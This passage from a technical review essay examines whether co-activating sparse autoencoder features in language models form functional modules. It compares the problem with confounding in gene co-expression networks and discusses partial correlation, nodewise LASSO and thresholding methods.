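These very large scores measure how sure we can be that there is some agreement, but not how strong it is. With 16,384 features, shuffled labels agree almost exactly as often as chance predicts, so even modest real agreement lies far outside the shuffled range. If each method had split the features into two equal halves, 50% of the features would be in matching halves by chance. A score of 954 standard deviations would require only about 64%, by a standard approximation for mutual information.

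The more important limitation is the null model. Both tests compare the real features with features whose directions are unrelated to when they fire. The results very firmly reject this null model, and in this sense Li and colleagues are right that their lobes are not a statistical fluke. But features that share only a topic could pass the same tests as features that serve the same function. To tell these apart, the null model would have to keep the effect of topic and remove joint use. Li and colleagues say they have not explained why the structure forms.

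### Whether geometry is independent evidence

Recent work on superposition suggests that features' directions may simply reflect which features fire together. If so, finding that features that fire together also point the same way adds no separate evidence that they share a function.

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, studied this in a setting where they knew the true features. They took Wikipedia text, cut it into chunks, and recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in each chunk. They then trained a small autoencoder to squeeze this list of words into far fewer numbers and recover it. Each word has a direction wᵢ, and the autoencoder estimates whether word i is present as

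f̂ᵢ = ReLU(‖wᵢ‖² fᵢ + Σⱼ (wᵢ · wⱼ) fⱼ + bᵢ)

fᵢ is 1 if word i is present and 0 if not, the sum runs over all the other words, bᵢ is a constant, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The sum is the interference, which is the effect other words have on the estimate for word i whenever their directions overlap with its own. In the usual account of superposition, interference is noise that a model should reduce by keeping directions apart.

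But interference can help when words are correlated. "December" and "Christmas" often appear in the same chunk, so if their directions overlap, the presence of "December" raises the estimate for "Christmas", often correctly. The autoencoder can save space by giving similar directions to words that occur together. It recovered "Beatles" and the surnames of the band's members fairly well in real chunks, but hardly at all when each word appeared alone. In 81% of the chunks containing "Beatles", the surrounding words improved the estimate.

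When Prieto and colleagues compressed the words into 200 numbers, the directions formed visible clusters, such as verbs, proper names and sports. The clusters weakened with 800 numbers and returned when the researchers added weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights. This autoencoder was trained only to recover the list of words. Its clusters came from correlations in the text and the pressure to compress.

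Language models also compress their inputs and are often trained with weight decay, so the same process could produce the agreement that Li and colleagues found. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) had already reported that correlations affect geometry, with correlated features sometimes merging into one. The word experiment then showed on real text that semantic clusters can arise this way.

However, some geometry does reflect function. Prieto and colleagues also trained a network to give the relative position of two American cities, for example that Seattle is north-west of Denver. No pair of cities appeared more than once, so the network had no correlations between cities to exploit, yet it still arranged them as a map. Removing the directions that encode the coordinates reduced accuracy from 98% to 22%, while removing everything else reduced it only to 93%.

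They suggest telling the two kinds of geometry apart by checking whether the arrangement of features matches their co-activation. If it does, correlations in the data are a likely explanation, whereas a clear arrangement of uncorrelated features is better explained by the task. By this standard, the agreement between geometry and co-activation in Gemma-2-2B is what we would expect if the data alone had shaped both. The word autoencoder is much simpler than a language model, so this doesn't prove that the data did, but geometry still cannot serve as independent confirmation.

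The autoencoder that supplies the features may also affect their geometry. According to *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (Costa and Tolooshams, 2026), some designs push features that fire together towards perpendicular directions. The effect is clearest when the autoencoder uses the same weights to detect a feature and to write it back, fixes the length of those weights and has no bias terms. Typical sparse autoencoders are less constrained, so their co-active features can overlap more. Co-activation and geometry might therefore agree to different degrees in two autoencoders trained on the same model.

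### Small groups that fire on the same token

Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom worked at the much finer scale of single tokens. They studied Gemma-2-2B and GPT-2 Small, an older OpenAI model for which dictionaries of many sizes exist. They compared how often two features fired together with the rate expected under a null model in which features fire independently.

Most features were nearly independent, meaning they had no strong partners and stayed on their own once the researchers removed weak links. A small minority formed clusters. Many pairs, though, fired together much less often than independence predicts, and some much more often. This test shows that the clusters are not chance coincidences between unrelated features, but it cannot show why the features are related.

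#### Larger dictionaries have smaller clusters

The researchers repeated the analysis on seven dictionaries for layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, with between 768 and 49,152 features. Co-activation and cluster size both fell steadily as the dictionaries grew. Part of the fall in co-activation is expected because the number of active features per token levels off at around 30, and any given pair is less likely to be active together when those 30 come from a larger dictionary. But pairs that co-activate more often than they would if they were independent also became less common.

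Clarke and colleagues offer a plausible explanation. A small dictionary may have room only for general features, such as "red" and "circle", which must both fire on a red circle. A larger one can have a single feature for "red circle", so the co-activation disappears even though the model has not changed. One of their GPT-2 clusters has five features that together track how far a character is from the start of the last part of a web address. They concede that this cluster may not reflect anything compositional in the model, because a larger dictionary could give each position its own feature.

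If a module vanishes when someone trains a larger autoencoder, that is a serious problem for the claim that it is a working part of the model, because a real part should not depend on the autoencoder's size. The larger dictionary may be hiding the part by covering its combinations one by one, but we cannot tell from co-activation alone which dictionary describes the model more accurately.

#### "Some of", "all of" and "many of"

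The best-known cluster, in layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, fires on the word "of" after an expression of quantity. Its central feature is active in all these contexts but responds most clearly to "one of". Three other features respond, respectively, to "one of" followed by a number, "some of" and "all of".

Mixtures of the features in this cluster have predictable meanings. The features for "some of" and "all of" fire together on phrases whose meaning falls between the two. These phrases tend to be something like "many of" when the "some of" feature is stronger, and something like "almost all of" when the "all of" feature is stronger. The researchers found a similar cluster in layer 18 and another in a sparser dictionary for layer 12, where the categories were more distinct and the features mixed less.

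This is good evidence that the features' strengths jointly carry information, but weaker evidence that the features jointly affect the model's output. The features fire after the model has read "many of", so their labels describe the text so far, and it is not obvious how removing them should change what the model writes. A functional claim would need to start with a prediction of that change.

The strongest argument for reading features as a group comes from a cluster for the days of the week in the first layer of GPT-2 Small. Seven of its features each respond to one day. The eighth looks like a second feature for Tuesday when viewed alone, so an analyst going through the dictionary one feature at a time would probably have mislabelled it. In combination with the others, it turns out to mark day names that lack a space in front of them. However, Clarke and colleagues could usually interpret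 each feature in the clusters on its own.

#### Ambiguity around "how"

Other clusters seem to form where a word has several possible readings. A cluster in layer 8 of GPT-2 Small fires on "how" and has features for degree ("how difficult this issue is"), manner ("how the EU should change") and questions about someone's state or situation ("How are ya?"). Clear examples mainly activate the features for one reading, while ambiguous ones, such as "how I train you", which could belong to a question or a statement, activate features for more than one. A cluster in Gemma-2-2B for possessive apostrophes similarly separates named people, generic people such as "the sellers", and objects.

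Clarke and colleagues suggest that such mixtures could show when a model is uncertain about what a word means. If so, one could use them to check whether a model has detected that an instruction is ambiguous. But an autoencoder without a separate feature for the middle can describe an activation between two feature directions only by using both features. It would therefore produce a mixture whether the model represented both readings or a single reading in between. One way to distinguish these cases would be to strengthen one of the features and see whether the model continues the text according to that reading.

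#### Missing members

Some clusters lack features that plainly belong with the others. In the first layer of Gemma-2-2B, a cluster for number words covers "two" to "ten" but not "one". To check whether their method had dropped a member by mistake, the researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier that finds the direction in the model's activations corresponding to number words, and compared that direction with the features in the dictionary. The closest match was a feature for "one", which was missing from the cluster because it rarely fired together with the others. The GPT-2 cluster for the months similarly lacks a feature for May, although the dictionary has one.

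A monitor built on the number cluster would miss the most common number word. The researchers suspect the cause is feature absorption, in which some features take over cases that properly belong to others.

The examples show that some clusters are interpretable, but we don't know what share are. In Gemma-2-2B, Clarke and colleagues looked for interpretable clusters among those with five to seven features, and they describe their wider search for examples as non-exhaustive. They found the Gemma clusters generally less interpretable than those in GPT-2.

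### Links between neighbouring layers

A computation in a language model usually takes several layers, so modules confined to one layer can capture at most part of it. *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* (Balcells, Lerner and colleagues, 2024) linked features in each layer of GPT-2 Small to features in the next. It compared about six billion pairs of features, with 24,576 features per layer, over 10 million tokens. The correlations were almost identical in a sample of 100 million tokens, so 10 million were enough for most pairs.

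Alongside correlation and Jaccard similarity, they used two directional measures. Sufficiency is how often the later feature fires when the earlier one does, and necessity is how often the earlier feature fires when the later one does.

Many of the strongest links connected copies of the same feature in different layers. For example, a feature for panic and alarm had a near-duplicate in each of the first six layers, with correlations of 0.96 to 0.99 between consecutive layers. Balcells and colleagues attribute such chains to the residual stream. But more than half of the features in each layer had no such match in the next, and in later layers about 80% had none.

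Other links looked more like computation. A feature for Estonia in layer 2 fired almost only when two features in layer 1 did, one for the Baltic region and one mainly for place names, especially Estonian ones. The researchers compare this to a logical AND. A feature for the word "Life" fired almost every time either of two earlier features did, one for organisations with "Life" in their names and one for names such as MetLife Stadium. This resembles a logical OR. These comparisons are loose, since an AND gate also fires whenever both of its inputs are on, and a feature that rarely fires without its two inputs may not do that.

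Balcells and colleagues then ran the Leiden and Louvain algorithms on the network. Many of the modules were chains of copies, with one feature per layer. Some connected different features. In one, a general feature for the word "evidence" led to a later feature for evidence in court. Another gathered features related to C++. But a module of 24 features covered both the names "Allen" and "Adams", which have little in common except that they are names.

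The researchers also tested pairs of features across the whole range of similarity by setting the earlier feature to zero and measuring how much the later one changed. More similar pairs had larger effects on average, but the relationship was weak, and weakest for Jaccard similarity. Redundancy may partly explain the weak relationship, since removing one earlier feature changes nothing if another can also trigger the later one. The test supports cautiously inferring a functional link from co-activation for pairs of features in adjacent layers. It does not extend to modules, because the researchers never removed a whole module, and they measured the effect on the next layer rather than on the model's output text.

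### Comparisons with the cortex

Deng and Jin instead asked whether the whole network of co-activations has the same shape as a brain network. They built a network for each layer of two Gemma 3 models, with 270 million and 1 billion parameters, and looked for four properties of the cortex: small-world structure, division into modules, a few highly connected hubs, and a mismatch between the network of physical connections and the network of correlated activity. They report all four in both models, at values similar to those in the cortex. Hubs and modules also had interpretable meanings, ranging from the handling of word fragments to syntax and semantics.

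Small-world structure means that a node's neighbours tend to be neighbours of one another, while any two nodes are only a few steps apart. *Looking Inside LLMs* (2026) gives the usual measure of the first property, the clustering coefficient:

Cᵢ = 2eᵢ / (dᵢ(dᵢ − 1))

Here dᵢ is the number of neighbours of node i, and eᵢ is the number of links among those neighbours. A feature with four neighbours has six possible links among them, so if three exist, its coefficient is 0.5. Researchers average this over the network to get C and compute the typical path length L. They then compare both with the values in randomised networks:

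σ = (C / C_rand) / (L / L_rand)

A network counts as small-world if σ is well above 1. Researchers usually make the randomised networks by swapping the ends of links at random, so each node keeps the same number of links but its neighbours change.

A network of correlations passes this comparison too easily. If feature A correlates at 0.9 with both B and C, then B and C must correlate with each other at 0.62 or more. Weaker correlations don't guarantee a link between B and C, but they still tend to form closed triangles. Swapping links destroys these triangles. A correlation network can therefore look strongly clustered next to its randomised version even if nothing in the model is organised into parts.

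*A Path Already Walked* argues more broadly that claims about small worlds, modules and hubs "mainly report preprocessing choices" unless researchers specify the nodes, links, threshold and null model. This matters especially for comparisons with the cortex. The nodes of a brain network are usually whole regions, each containing a vast number of cells, while the nodes here are 16,384 dictionary entries. Clustering and path length both depend on how many links a researcher keeps, so similar values in two such different networks are hard to interpret. Calling the hubs "scale-free" is a claim about the exact distribution of links, and researchers dispute such claims for networks in general.

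A more informative control would be a network built from the same million tokens, linking words that occur together. If that network has the same clustering, modules and hubs, these properties belong to language, and we would learn little about the model from them. If the features show clearly more structure than the words, something in the model would have to explain the extra structure.

Even a close match with the cortex would not establish that the modules are functional units. Sun and colleagues also take ideas from brain mapping, but neuroscientists relied heavily on injuries and on experiments in which people perform tasks, not on the shape of a network, to learn what brain regions do. The fourth property on Deng and Jin's list would even count against the modules being functional units. If correlated activity in a language model departs from the model's direct connections, as it does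 in the cortex, then co-activation is a poor guide to which features act on which others.

### Which standards the modules meet

The researchers found all of these modules by looking for features that fire together. But the span of text over which features count as firing together ranges from a single token, such as "of", to a 256-token block of code, so the results don't jointly support one kind of module. Only Clarke and colleagues directly checked whether the features fire together more than independent features would.

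Features in the same module often have similar meanings, at least in the modules that researchers chose to present. The days of the week and the expressions of quantity are convincing examples. But the missing "one" and the mixture of Allen and Adams show that co-activation can leave out features that share a module's meaning and include features that don't.

Deng and colleagues tested whether their modules change the output in predictable ways, but the only evidence for the other teams' modules is co-activation. Balcells and colleagues came closest to such a test, but they ablated one feature at a time. So it is also untested whether the other teams' modules meet the remaining standard, doing the same job in new contexts. These modules fire in many contexts, since they come from large collections of text, but that doesn't show that they have the same effect each time. Clarke and colleagues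 describe some of their clusters as functional units, meaning that a reader has to interpret the features together, but they did not measure what the model does without those clusters.

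## Correlation without a shared function

Inferring function from co-activation assumes that features fire together because the model uses them together. Comparing co-activation with chance cannot establish this. Biologists have long had the same problem with genes, and have measured how much of the correlation in their data has little to do with genes working together.

### A tissue sample is a mixture of cells

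Samples of brain tissue contain neurons, supporting cells and blood vessels in varying proportions, and laboratories often measure the RNA of a whole sample at once. If two genes are active only in neurons, a sample with more neurons will contain more RNA from both. Their RNA levels then correlate across samples even if neither gene influences the other inside any cell.

Farahbod and Pavlidis (2020), in *Untangling the effects of cellular composition on coexpression analysis*, write this as a weighted sum:

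x(g, s) = Σₖ c(g, k) w(k, s)

Here x(g, s) is the measured expression of gene g in sample s, c(g, k) is the gene's expression in cell type k, and w(k, s) is the share of that cell type in the sample. The model leaves out regulation, since c is the same in every sample. It still predicts that any two genes with similar profiles across cell types will correlate.

To see how much real variation follows this pattern, they used the main components of expression among marker genes for five major cell types to predict the expression of other genes in human cortex. For the median gene, this explained 68% of the variation. When they fitted the same model to single nuclei from one type of neuron, where the mix of cells cannot vary, it explained 4% on average. Of the 69 clusters of co-expressed genes they found in the cortex data, ten were rich in marker genes, and those ten contained 49% of all the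 links in the network. *Cell-Type Heterogeneity in Adipose Tissue Is Associated with Complex Traits* reports a similar result in fat tissue, where 11 of 13 WGCNA modules correlated with the proportion of some cell type.

The 68% may overstate the effect of cell types, because technical differences between samples also affect marker genes. *Investigating trait variability of gene co-expression network architecture in brain* attributes about 4% of the variation on average to the proportion of neurons, and almost 70% to technical, genomic and unknown factors. But Farahbod and Pavlidis found that marker genes predict better than random sets of genes with similar expression, so cell types account for some of the fit. The exact division matters less than the total to a biologist looking for genes that work together, because neither the mix of cells nor the quality of a sample reflects regulation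 inside a cell.

Repeating the analysis on new data would not catch such modules, because they replicate very well. Two networks from whole brain tissue shared 14 times as many links as expected by chance. Most networks built from a single cell type shared at most about twice as many links with the whole-tissue network as expected by chance. Farahbod and Pavlidis conclude that whole-tissue networks agree mostly because every brain has the same cell types and the samples in every set vary in how much of each type they contain.

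In another of their examples, someone who looked only at whole tissue would correctly conclude that two genes are related, but for the wrong reason. The genes, CALM3 and NRGN, are correlated within excitatory neurons and highly correlated in whole tissue. But the whole-tissue correlation arises mostly because both genes are very active in excitatory neurons and the samples contain different amounts of those neurons. Correcting for cell types moved the pair from the 97th percentile of correlations to the 82nd.

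### Corrections and their costs

*Introduction to correlation networks* lists other sources of misleading correlation besides the mix of cells, including the temperature at which the individuals lived, their ages and laboratory conditions. Samples that a laboratory processes together tend to share distortions, known as batch effects, which make the expression of otherwise unrelated genes rise and fall together.

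Parsana, Ruberman and colleagues (2019), in *Addressing confounding artifacts in reconstruction of gene co-expression networks*, proposed a remedy that doesn't require knowing the source. They expect most genes to have direct links to only a few others, so a pattern across thousands of genes is probably an artefact. They find the largest principal components of the data, subtract the part of each gene's expression that those components predict, and build the network from what remains.

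They tried this on the 5,000 most variable genes in eight human tissues, with 304 to 430 samples each, and counted a link as false if the two genes had no known pathway in common. The correction reduced the proportion of false links in most tissues for WGCNA and for a method based on partial correlation, though lung tissue improved only moderately. Adjusting for one known nuisance variable at a time, such as RNA quality, made no visible difference. The corrected networks were also much sparser, and WGCNA left more genes without a module.

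A sparser network can have fewer false links just because it has fewer links overall. To check for this, Cote, Young and Huckins (2022), in *Comparison of confound adjustment methods in the construction of gene co-expression networks*, also counted the real links that each method missed. Removing principal components lowered the rate of false links in two of the three tissues the studies shared, but missed more of the real ones. Across seven data sets, none of the five corrections they tried made the networks substantially more accurate than no correction. Parsana and colleagues themselves warn that removing principal components can remove real biological signal if a network has very dense parts, or if the samples differ as much as cancerous and healthy tissue do.

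Farahbod and Pavlidis also had mixed results. Correcting for cell types cut the density of links in three clusters of neuronal genes to between a half and a fourteenth of its former value, and the remaining links agreed better with single-cell data. Clusters of housekeeping genes, which nearly all cells need, often gained links that the stronger correlations had hidden. But agreement with single-cell data did not significantly improve across the whole network, and they write that correction "may not be a panacea".

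### Two features that share only a corpus

A corpus mixes kinds of documents as tissue mixes kinds of cells. Suppose half of a corpus is code, and features A and B each fire on 10% of the code tokens, independently of each other, and on no other tokens. In a million tokens, each feature fires 50,000 times, and they fire together on about 5,000 tokens. If they were independent across the whole corpus, they would fire together on about 2,500. The phi coefficient is about 0.05, low enough that most analysts would ignore it.

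If we count by blocks of 256 tokens, and no block mixes code and prose, phi for the same two features is almost exactly 1. The chance that A fires on no token in a block of code is 0.9²⁵⁶, or about two in a trillion, and the same goes for B. So both features fire in practically every block of code, and neither fires in any block of prose.

In general, if a share p of the samples are code and each feature fires in a share q of those samples, independently and nowhere else, then

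φ = q(1 − p) / (1 − pq)

Making the samples longer doesn't change p, but it raises q, and phi rises with it. Rarer features show the same effect less strongly:

| Share of code tokens on which each feature fires | Phi by token | Phi by 256-token block |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.05 | 1.00 |
| 1% | 0.005 | 0.86 |
| 0.1% | 0.0005 | 0.13 |

The soft threshold offers little protection, because with β = 6 the correlation of 0.86 in the middle row still gives a link of 0.40. The problem remains even if the topic is a small part of the corpus. If code made up 1% of the text instead of half, the middle row's block correlation would rise to 0.92.

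A and B fire together 1/p times as often as a null model of independent features predicts, even though that model corrects for how often each feature fires. This ratio is the same however common or rare the two features are. They fire together twice as often as predicted if code is half the corpus, and a hundred times as often if it is 1%. The correction fails because it uses each feature's overall rate, while both rates change together when the text changes from prose to code. Pointwise mutual information depends only on this ratio, so it would make features from a rare topic look very closely related.

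Li and colleagues used blocks of this length, so their group of code and mathematics features could consist largely of pairs like A and B. Winnicki and colleagues' biology map matched the textbook's chapters best when they counted co-activation over sentences and paragraphs. In passages of that length, two features can relate to the same subject without being active on the same token.

If we know which documents are code, we can correct for this by computing correlations separately for each kind of document. Among the 500,000 code tokens, A and B each fire on 50,000, so independence predicts 5,000 joint firings. That matches the observed number, so the correlation within code is zero. We could also shuffle each feature's firings only among tokens of the same kind and use the result as the null model. A pair that does work together on code would pass either test, because its members would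 fire together more often than other features that are equally common in code.

It is hard to decide what counts as a kind of document. Code divides into languages, and each language into web pages, numerical work, tests and so on, and features can be active in the same category without sharing a function. Dividing the corpus more finely removes more of these correlations, but it also removes real structure. A module that recognises code would be active throughout the code and inactive elsewhere, so its features would not vary within code and could not be correlated there. Parsana and colleagues have much the same problem with cancerous and healthy tissue.

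### Correlations that come from the dictionary

Even with a perfectly balanced corpus, co-activation would partly reflect how the sparse autoencoder divides the model's activity. The autoencoder can split one thing into several features or hide a relationship between two features.

#### Splitting and absorption

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) looked for features that detect a token's first letter. In one dictionary for Gemma-2-2B, they found two features for the letter L, one for tokens starting with "l" and one for tokens starting with "L". The two hardly ever fire on the same token, but most paragraphs contain both kinds of word, so a token-level analysis would keep them apart and a block-level analysis would link them. The link would be real in a sense, but it would rejoin one feature that the dictionary had split rather than identify several parts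 that cooperate.

Absorption can stop a feature from firing on a token it should detect. Another dictionary has a feature that seems to detect tokens starting with S, but it stays off for "short", although the model can spell the word. A feature for "short" fires instead, and Chanin and colleagues showed that it also supplies the information about the first letter. Ablating it on "short" greatly reduced the model's tendency to answer S. When they first removed the "starts with S" direction from the feature, ablating it no longer had a significant effect.

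The autoencoder does this because of the sparsity penalty. The token "short" starts with S, so describing it accurately takes two features, one for "short" and one for starting with S. If the feature for "short" includes the direction for S, it reconstructs the activation equally well on its own and incurs a smaller penalty. Chanin and colleagues reproduced this with four artificial features, one active 25% of the time and the others 5% each. When all four were independent, the autoencoder recovered them perfectly. When one of the rarer features could fire only together with the common one, the autoencoder learned a version of the common feature that switched off whenever the rarer one was on.

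At these rates, the true features have a phi of 0.40, but the learned features never fire together, so their phi is −0.11. Absorption therefore makes a general concept and a special case of it look slightly opposed in a co-activation network, although they plainly belong together. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of published ones, and changing the dictionary's size or sparsity did not eliminate it. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* gives a more general reason to expect absorption. It derives both splitting and absorption, without assumptions about the data, from conditions that any optimal dictionary must meet.

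#### Competition for places

TopK autoencoders activate a fixed number of features on each token, so one feature can become active only if another becomes inactive. This creates a negative correlation between features, but its average is tiny in a large dictionary. If all n features are equally likely to be active, the average correlation between pairs is −1/(n − 1), or about −0.00006 for a dictionary of 16,384 features.

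Competition can also create positive correlations between unrelated weak features. Suppose half of all tokens activate so many strong features that weak ones never get a place. On the other half, weak features C and D each fire 10% of the time, independently. The calculation is the same as in the code example, with uncrowded tokens in place of code tokens, so phi is again 0.05. C and D are correlated because strong features exclude them both on the same tokens.

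In some designs, competition removes nearly all the co-activation a researcher might want to study. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (2026) used images to build networks in which a link means that one feature nearly always fires when another does. For autoencoders based on matching pursuit, the network was usually empty. Matching pursuit chooses features one at a time and subtracts each one's contribution before choosing the next, which leaves little for a similar feature to explain.

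#### Exclusion is almost invisible

Features that never fire together can also belong to the same functional unit, but if they are rare, their phi is only just below zero. For two features that each fire on 1% of tokens, it is −0.01. In a million tokens, we would expect 100 joint firings by chance, so finding none is overwhelming evidence that the features fire together less often than chance would predict. The pair would still look unrelated in a correlation network.

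Such features matter if a model represents some concepts as a continuous range. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, found that Llama 3.1 8B arranges years, temperatures and days of the week along curves or surfaces, and that autoencoders cover these with many features, each responding to a limited part. For years, most autoencoders learned some features for the last digit, which fire on every tenth year, and others for the decade. The features for years ending in 7 and years ending in 8 never fire on the same year, yet the model's representation of the year depends on both. A search for features that fire on the same token would tend to separate them.

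### Partial correlation

Statisticians have a standard way to ask whether two variables are related once we allow for everything else in the data. For features A and B, we predict each one from all the other features by linear regression and then correlate the errors of the two predictions. The result is their partial correlation. With only one other feature, C, it is

r(AB | C) = (r(AB) − r(AC) r(BC)) / √((1 − r(AC)²)(1 − r(BC)²))

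If variables A and B each correlate at 0.8 with C and have no other connection, they will correlate with each other at 0.64, which looks like a strong relationship. Their partial correlation controlling for C is zero, because the numerator is 0.64 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 0. *A Partial Correlation Spike-and-Slab Estimator for Sparse Gaussian Graphical Models* (Arenaza, Samengo and Risau-Gusman, 2026) explains that an ordinary correlation adds up the contributions of every path between two variables, including paths through other variables. A network with few direct links can therefore produce correlations between almost every pair of variables.

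With tens of thousands of features, ordinary regression has far too many coefficients to estimate reliably. Nodewise LASSO, which Meinshausen and Bühlmann introduced in *High-dimensional graphs and variable selection with the Lasso*, runs a separate regression for each feature j and chooses the coefficients β that minimise

mean of (fⱼ − Σₖ βₖ fₖ)² + λ Σₖ |βₖ|

The second term is an L1 penalty, which many sparse autoencoders also use. It sets most coefficients to exactly zero, and the features with nonzero coefficients are the neighbours of feature j. Meinshausen and Bühlmann proved that the method can recover the correct network even when there are many more variables than observations, provided each variable has few neighbours.

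Conditioning on other features can also create correlations between unrelated features. Let A and B be independent features that each fire on 1% of tokens, and let C be a general feature that fires whenever either of them does. If C is on and A is off, B must be on, and the partial correlation of A and B given C is −0.99. Dictionaries contain both general and specific features, so this could well happen in practice, at least where absorption has not stopped the general one from firing.

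### Conditional-dependence graphs over features

In 2026, *preliminary results on building graphs from saes* applied nodewise LASSO to language-model features. Its main experiment used a dictionary for layer 10 of Gemma 2 27B and text from FineWeb, a large collection of web pages. To keep the regressions manageable, it first computed ordinary correlations and kept only the features with the strongest statistically significant correlations as candidates for each feature. It then used LASSO to regress each feature on its candidates, and linked two features only if each helped predict the other.

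The researcher repeated the procedure on 30 random samples of the text. For each sample, they also ran it on a copy with every feature's activations shuffled, to see how many links would appear by chance.

| Minimum number of resamples with the link | Links found | Links expected by chance | Estimated share false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 204,609 | 196,273 | 96% |
| 2 | 57,047 | 1,981 | 3.5% |
| 3 | 31,429 | 110 | 0.35% |
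| 5 | 15,165 | 1 | 0.007% |
| 10 | 5,286 | 0 | 0% |
| 20 | 1,389 | 0 | 0% |
| 30 | 302 | 0 | 0% |

A single run of the analysis therefore gives little reason to trust any particular link. The 96% is probably too high, though. The first row includes the 57,047 links from the second, and only about 2,000 of those should be false, so at least a quarter of the links in the first row are not due to chance. Requiring a link to appear twice removes most of the chance findings.

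The researcher inspected only the 302 links that appeared every time, which connect 227 features, or about 0.2% of the dictionary. Many of the groups were tiny and seemed to contain mostly duplicates of the same feature, with very similar directions. Five groups of five to nine features had clear grammatical themes: possessive pronouns, forms of "to be", "which", "who" or "that" followed by a verb, "has been", and negations. A group of 98 features was harder to interpret. Parts of it covered names or phrases beginning with "the", but other parts mixed technical jargon, legal language and code, and many parts included a feature that did not fit.

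These groups are more than noise, but they could still reflect feature splitting. Nine features for possessive pronouns may be pieces of one feature that a smaller dictionary would have kept whole. Conditioning does not remove this kind of correlation and may even favour it, because the best predictor of a feature is often its near-duplicate. Grammar could also explain the links without the model using the features together, since "has" and "been" occur together in text.

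The shuffled copies don't rule out either possibility, because shuffling each feature separately also destroys its relationship to the topic and the grammar. Shuffling each feature within each kind of document would be a stricter test.

The researcher presents the work as a proof of concept and acknowledges its limits. LASSO coefficients correspond exactly to conditional dependence only for normally distributed data, and feature strengths are far from normally distributed because they are nearly always zero. Stability means that a link reappears in new samples of the same collection, which doesn't establish that the features describe the model accurately. The method also has several settings that need more testing, and each resample had only one shuffled copy. Because the first step selects candidates by ordinary correlation, the network refines the correlation network and cannot find relationships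 that correlation misses. Pairs of features that exclude each other would be unlikely to pass this step. But the step gives some protection against false links like the one between A and B given C, because A and B are uncorrelated to begin with.

A follow-up paper, *Conditional Dependence Structure in Sparse Autoencoder Features*, compared networks from FineWeb with networks from WMDP-bio, a collection of biology texts relevant to biosecurity. Some structure appeared in both and some in only one. Neither the similarity of the features' directions nor their ordinary correlations explained the networks well, so conditioning changes the result substantially.

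Links that appear in only one collection could mean that the model uses its features differently on biology texts, or that those texts combine subjects differently. We cannot tell which from the network alone. Links that appear in both collections are better candidates for joint use, but this is still weak evidence. All English text has the same grammar, so links that come from grammar should replicate just as well as links that come from cell types do in the brain networks.

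### Common causes that nobody measured

Partial correlation can remove the influence of a third feature only if that feature is in the data. In the code example, a feature that fired on every code token and nowhere else would solve the problem, because A and B are independent once we know the text is code. A dictionary may lack such a feature, and absorption is a reason to doubt that a general feature will fire everywhere it should.

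Other features that respond to the same topic can partly stand in for it. Suppose a group of features each correlate at 0.8 with a hidden topic and are otherwise unrelated. Any two of them correlate at 0.64. Conditioning on one other feature from the group lowers this to 0.39, and conditioning on a hundred lowers it to about 0.01. Conditioning therefore works fairly well for a broad subject like code, which has thousands of features, but badly for something that few features in the dictionary respond to, such as a licence notice that appears word for word in many source files. If only three features respond to the notice, they will stay correlated after conditioning, whether or not the model uses them together.

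Even in the favourable case, the topic's influence remains as a faint link between every pair of features in the group. *A Computationally Efficient Method for Learning Exponential Family Distributions* (2021) notes that leaving out hidden variables typically produces many more links than the true network has. LASSO will remove most of the faint links, but may keep a few, chosen more or less arbitrarily, as stand-ins for the topic.

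One solution is to estimate the hidden causes along with the network. For normally distributed data, *Latent variable graphical model selection via convex optimization* (2010) splits the inverse of the covariance matrix, which gives the partial correlations, into a sparse part that contains the direct links and a low-rank part, generated by a small number of patterns, that absorbs the effects of hidden variables. When *Efficient Latent Variable Graphical Model Selection via Split Bregman Method* (2011) applied this approach to gene expression, a few dozen hidden variables explained most of the correlations.

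If this method were applied to features, the low-rank part could absorb topics, genres and document formats without anyone labeling them. But the method relies on having far fewer hidden causes than features, and text has a great many subjects and styles. The low-rank part would also absorb any functional module broad enough to affect much of the dictionary, just as removing principal components can remove real biological signal.

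Bhalla and colleagues used the Ising model, which comes from physics and is better suited to features that are either on or off. It gives each feature a field, which accounts for how often the feature fires, and each pair of features a coupling, which measures their direct relationship given all the others. Couplings can be strongly negative, so two features that cover different parts of the same range no longer look unrelated. In a test on nine features, three each for colours, days and temperatures, couplings separated the three groups clearly, while ordinary correlation did not. The simple probability that one feature fires given that another does also separated them clearly. That probability ignores the remaining features, so the test does not show that the improvement came from conditioning on them.

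Couplings, like partial correlations, condition only on features in the dictionary, so they cannot account for causes outside it. Negative couplings also need careful interpretation. Features for Arabic script and for Python keywords would be active together as rarely as features for two different days, simply because few texts contain both. Methods that only observe the model on ordinary text cannot guarantee that they have accounted for every such cause, so switching features off while keeping the text the same is a stronger test.

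## Thresholds, settings and the number of modules

Inferring function from co-activation also assumes that the grouping does not depend on arbitrary settings. Every method described so far has settings, and few of these settings have an accepted rule for choosing a value. WGCNA's power β has such a rule, but it is poorly justified.

### Choosing the power

WGCNA users normally pick the smallest β that makes the network approximately scale-free. A network is scale-free if the fraction of nodes with connectivity k follows a power law,

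p(k) ∝ k^(−α)

so most nodes have few links and a handful have a great many. On a plot of log p(k) against log k, a power law is a straight line. The software therefore sorts genes into bins by connectivity, fits a line to the logarithms, and reports R², the share of the variation that the line explains. Users typically try powers from 1 to 20 and take the first with an R² above 0.8, while checking that the average connectivity has not fallen too low. Zhang and Horvath proposed the rule at a time when biologists had reported power laws in many kinds of biological network.

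Those reports may have overstated the evidence for power laws. Broido and Clauset (2018), in *Scale-free networks are rare*, tested 927 network data sets, over half of them biological. They fitted a power law to the upper end of each distribution, checked whether the data could plausibly have come from it, and compared it with alternatives such as the log-normal distribution, which can look almost the same. This is a much stricter test than fitting a line to binned logarithms. Only 4% of the data sets showed the strongest evidence of a power law, and 52% showed the weakest.

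Whether real networks are scale-free is still disputed. *True scale-free networks hidden by finite size effects* (2019) argues that strict statistical tests can wrongly reject a power law because real networks are finite. It draws smaller random samples of nodes from real networks and finds that, in many of them, the distributions change with size as physicists expect of a scale-free system.

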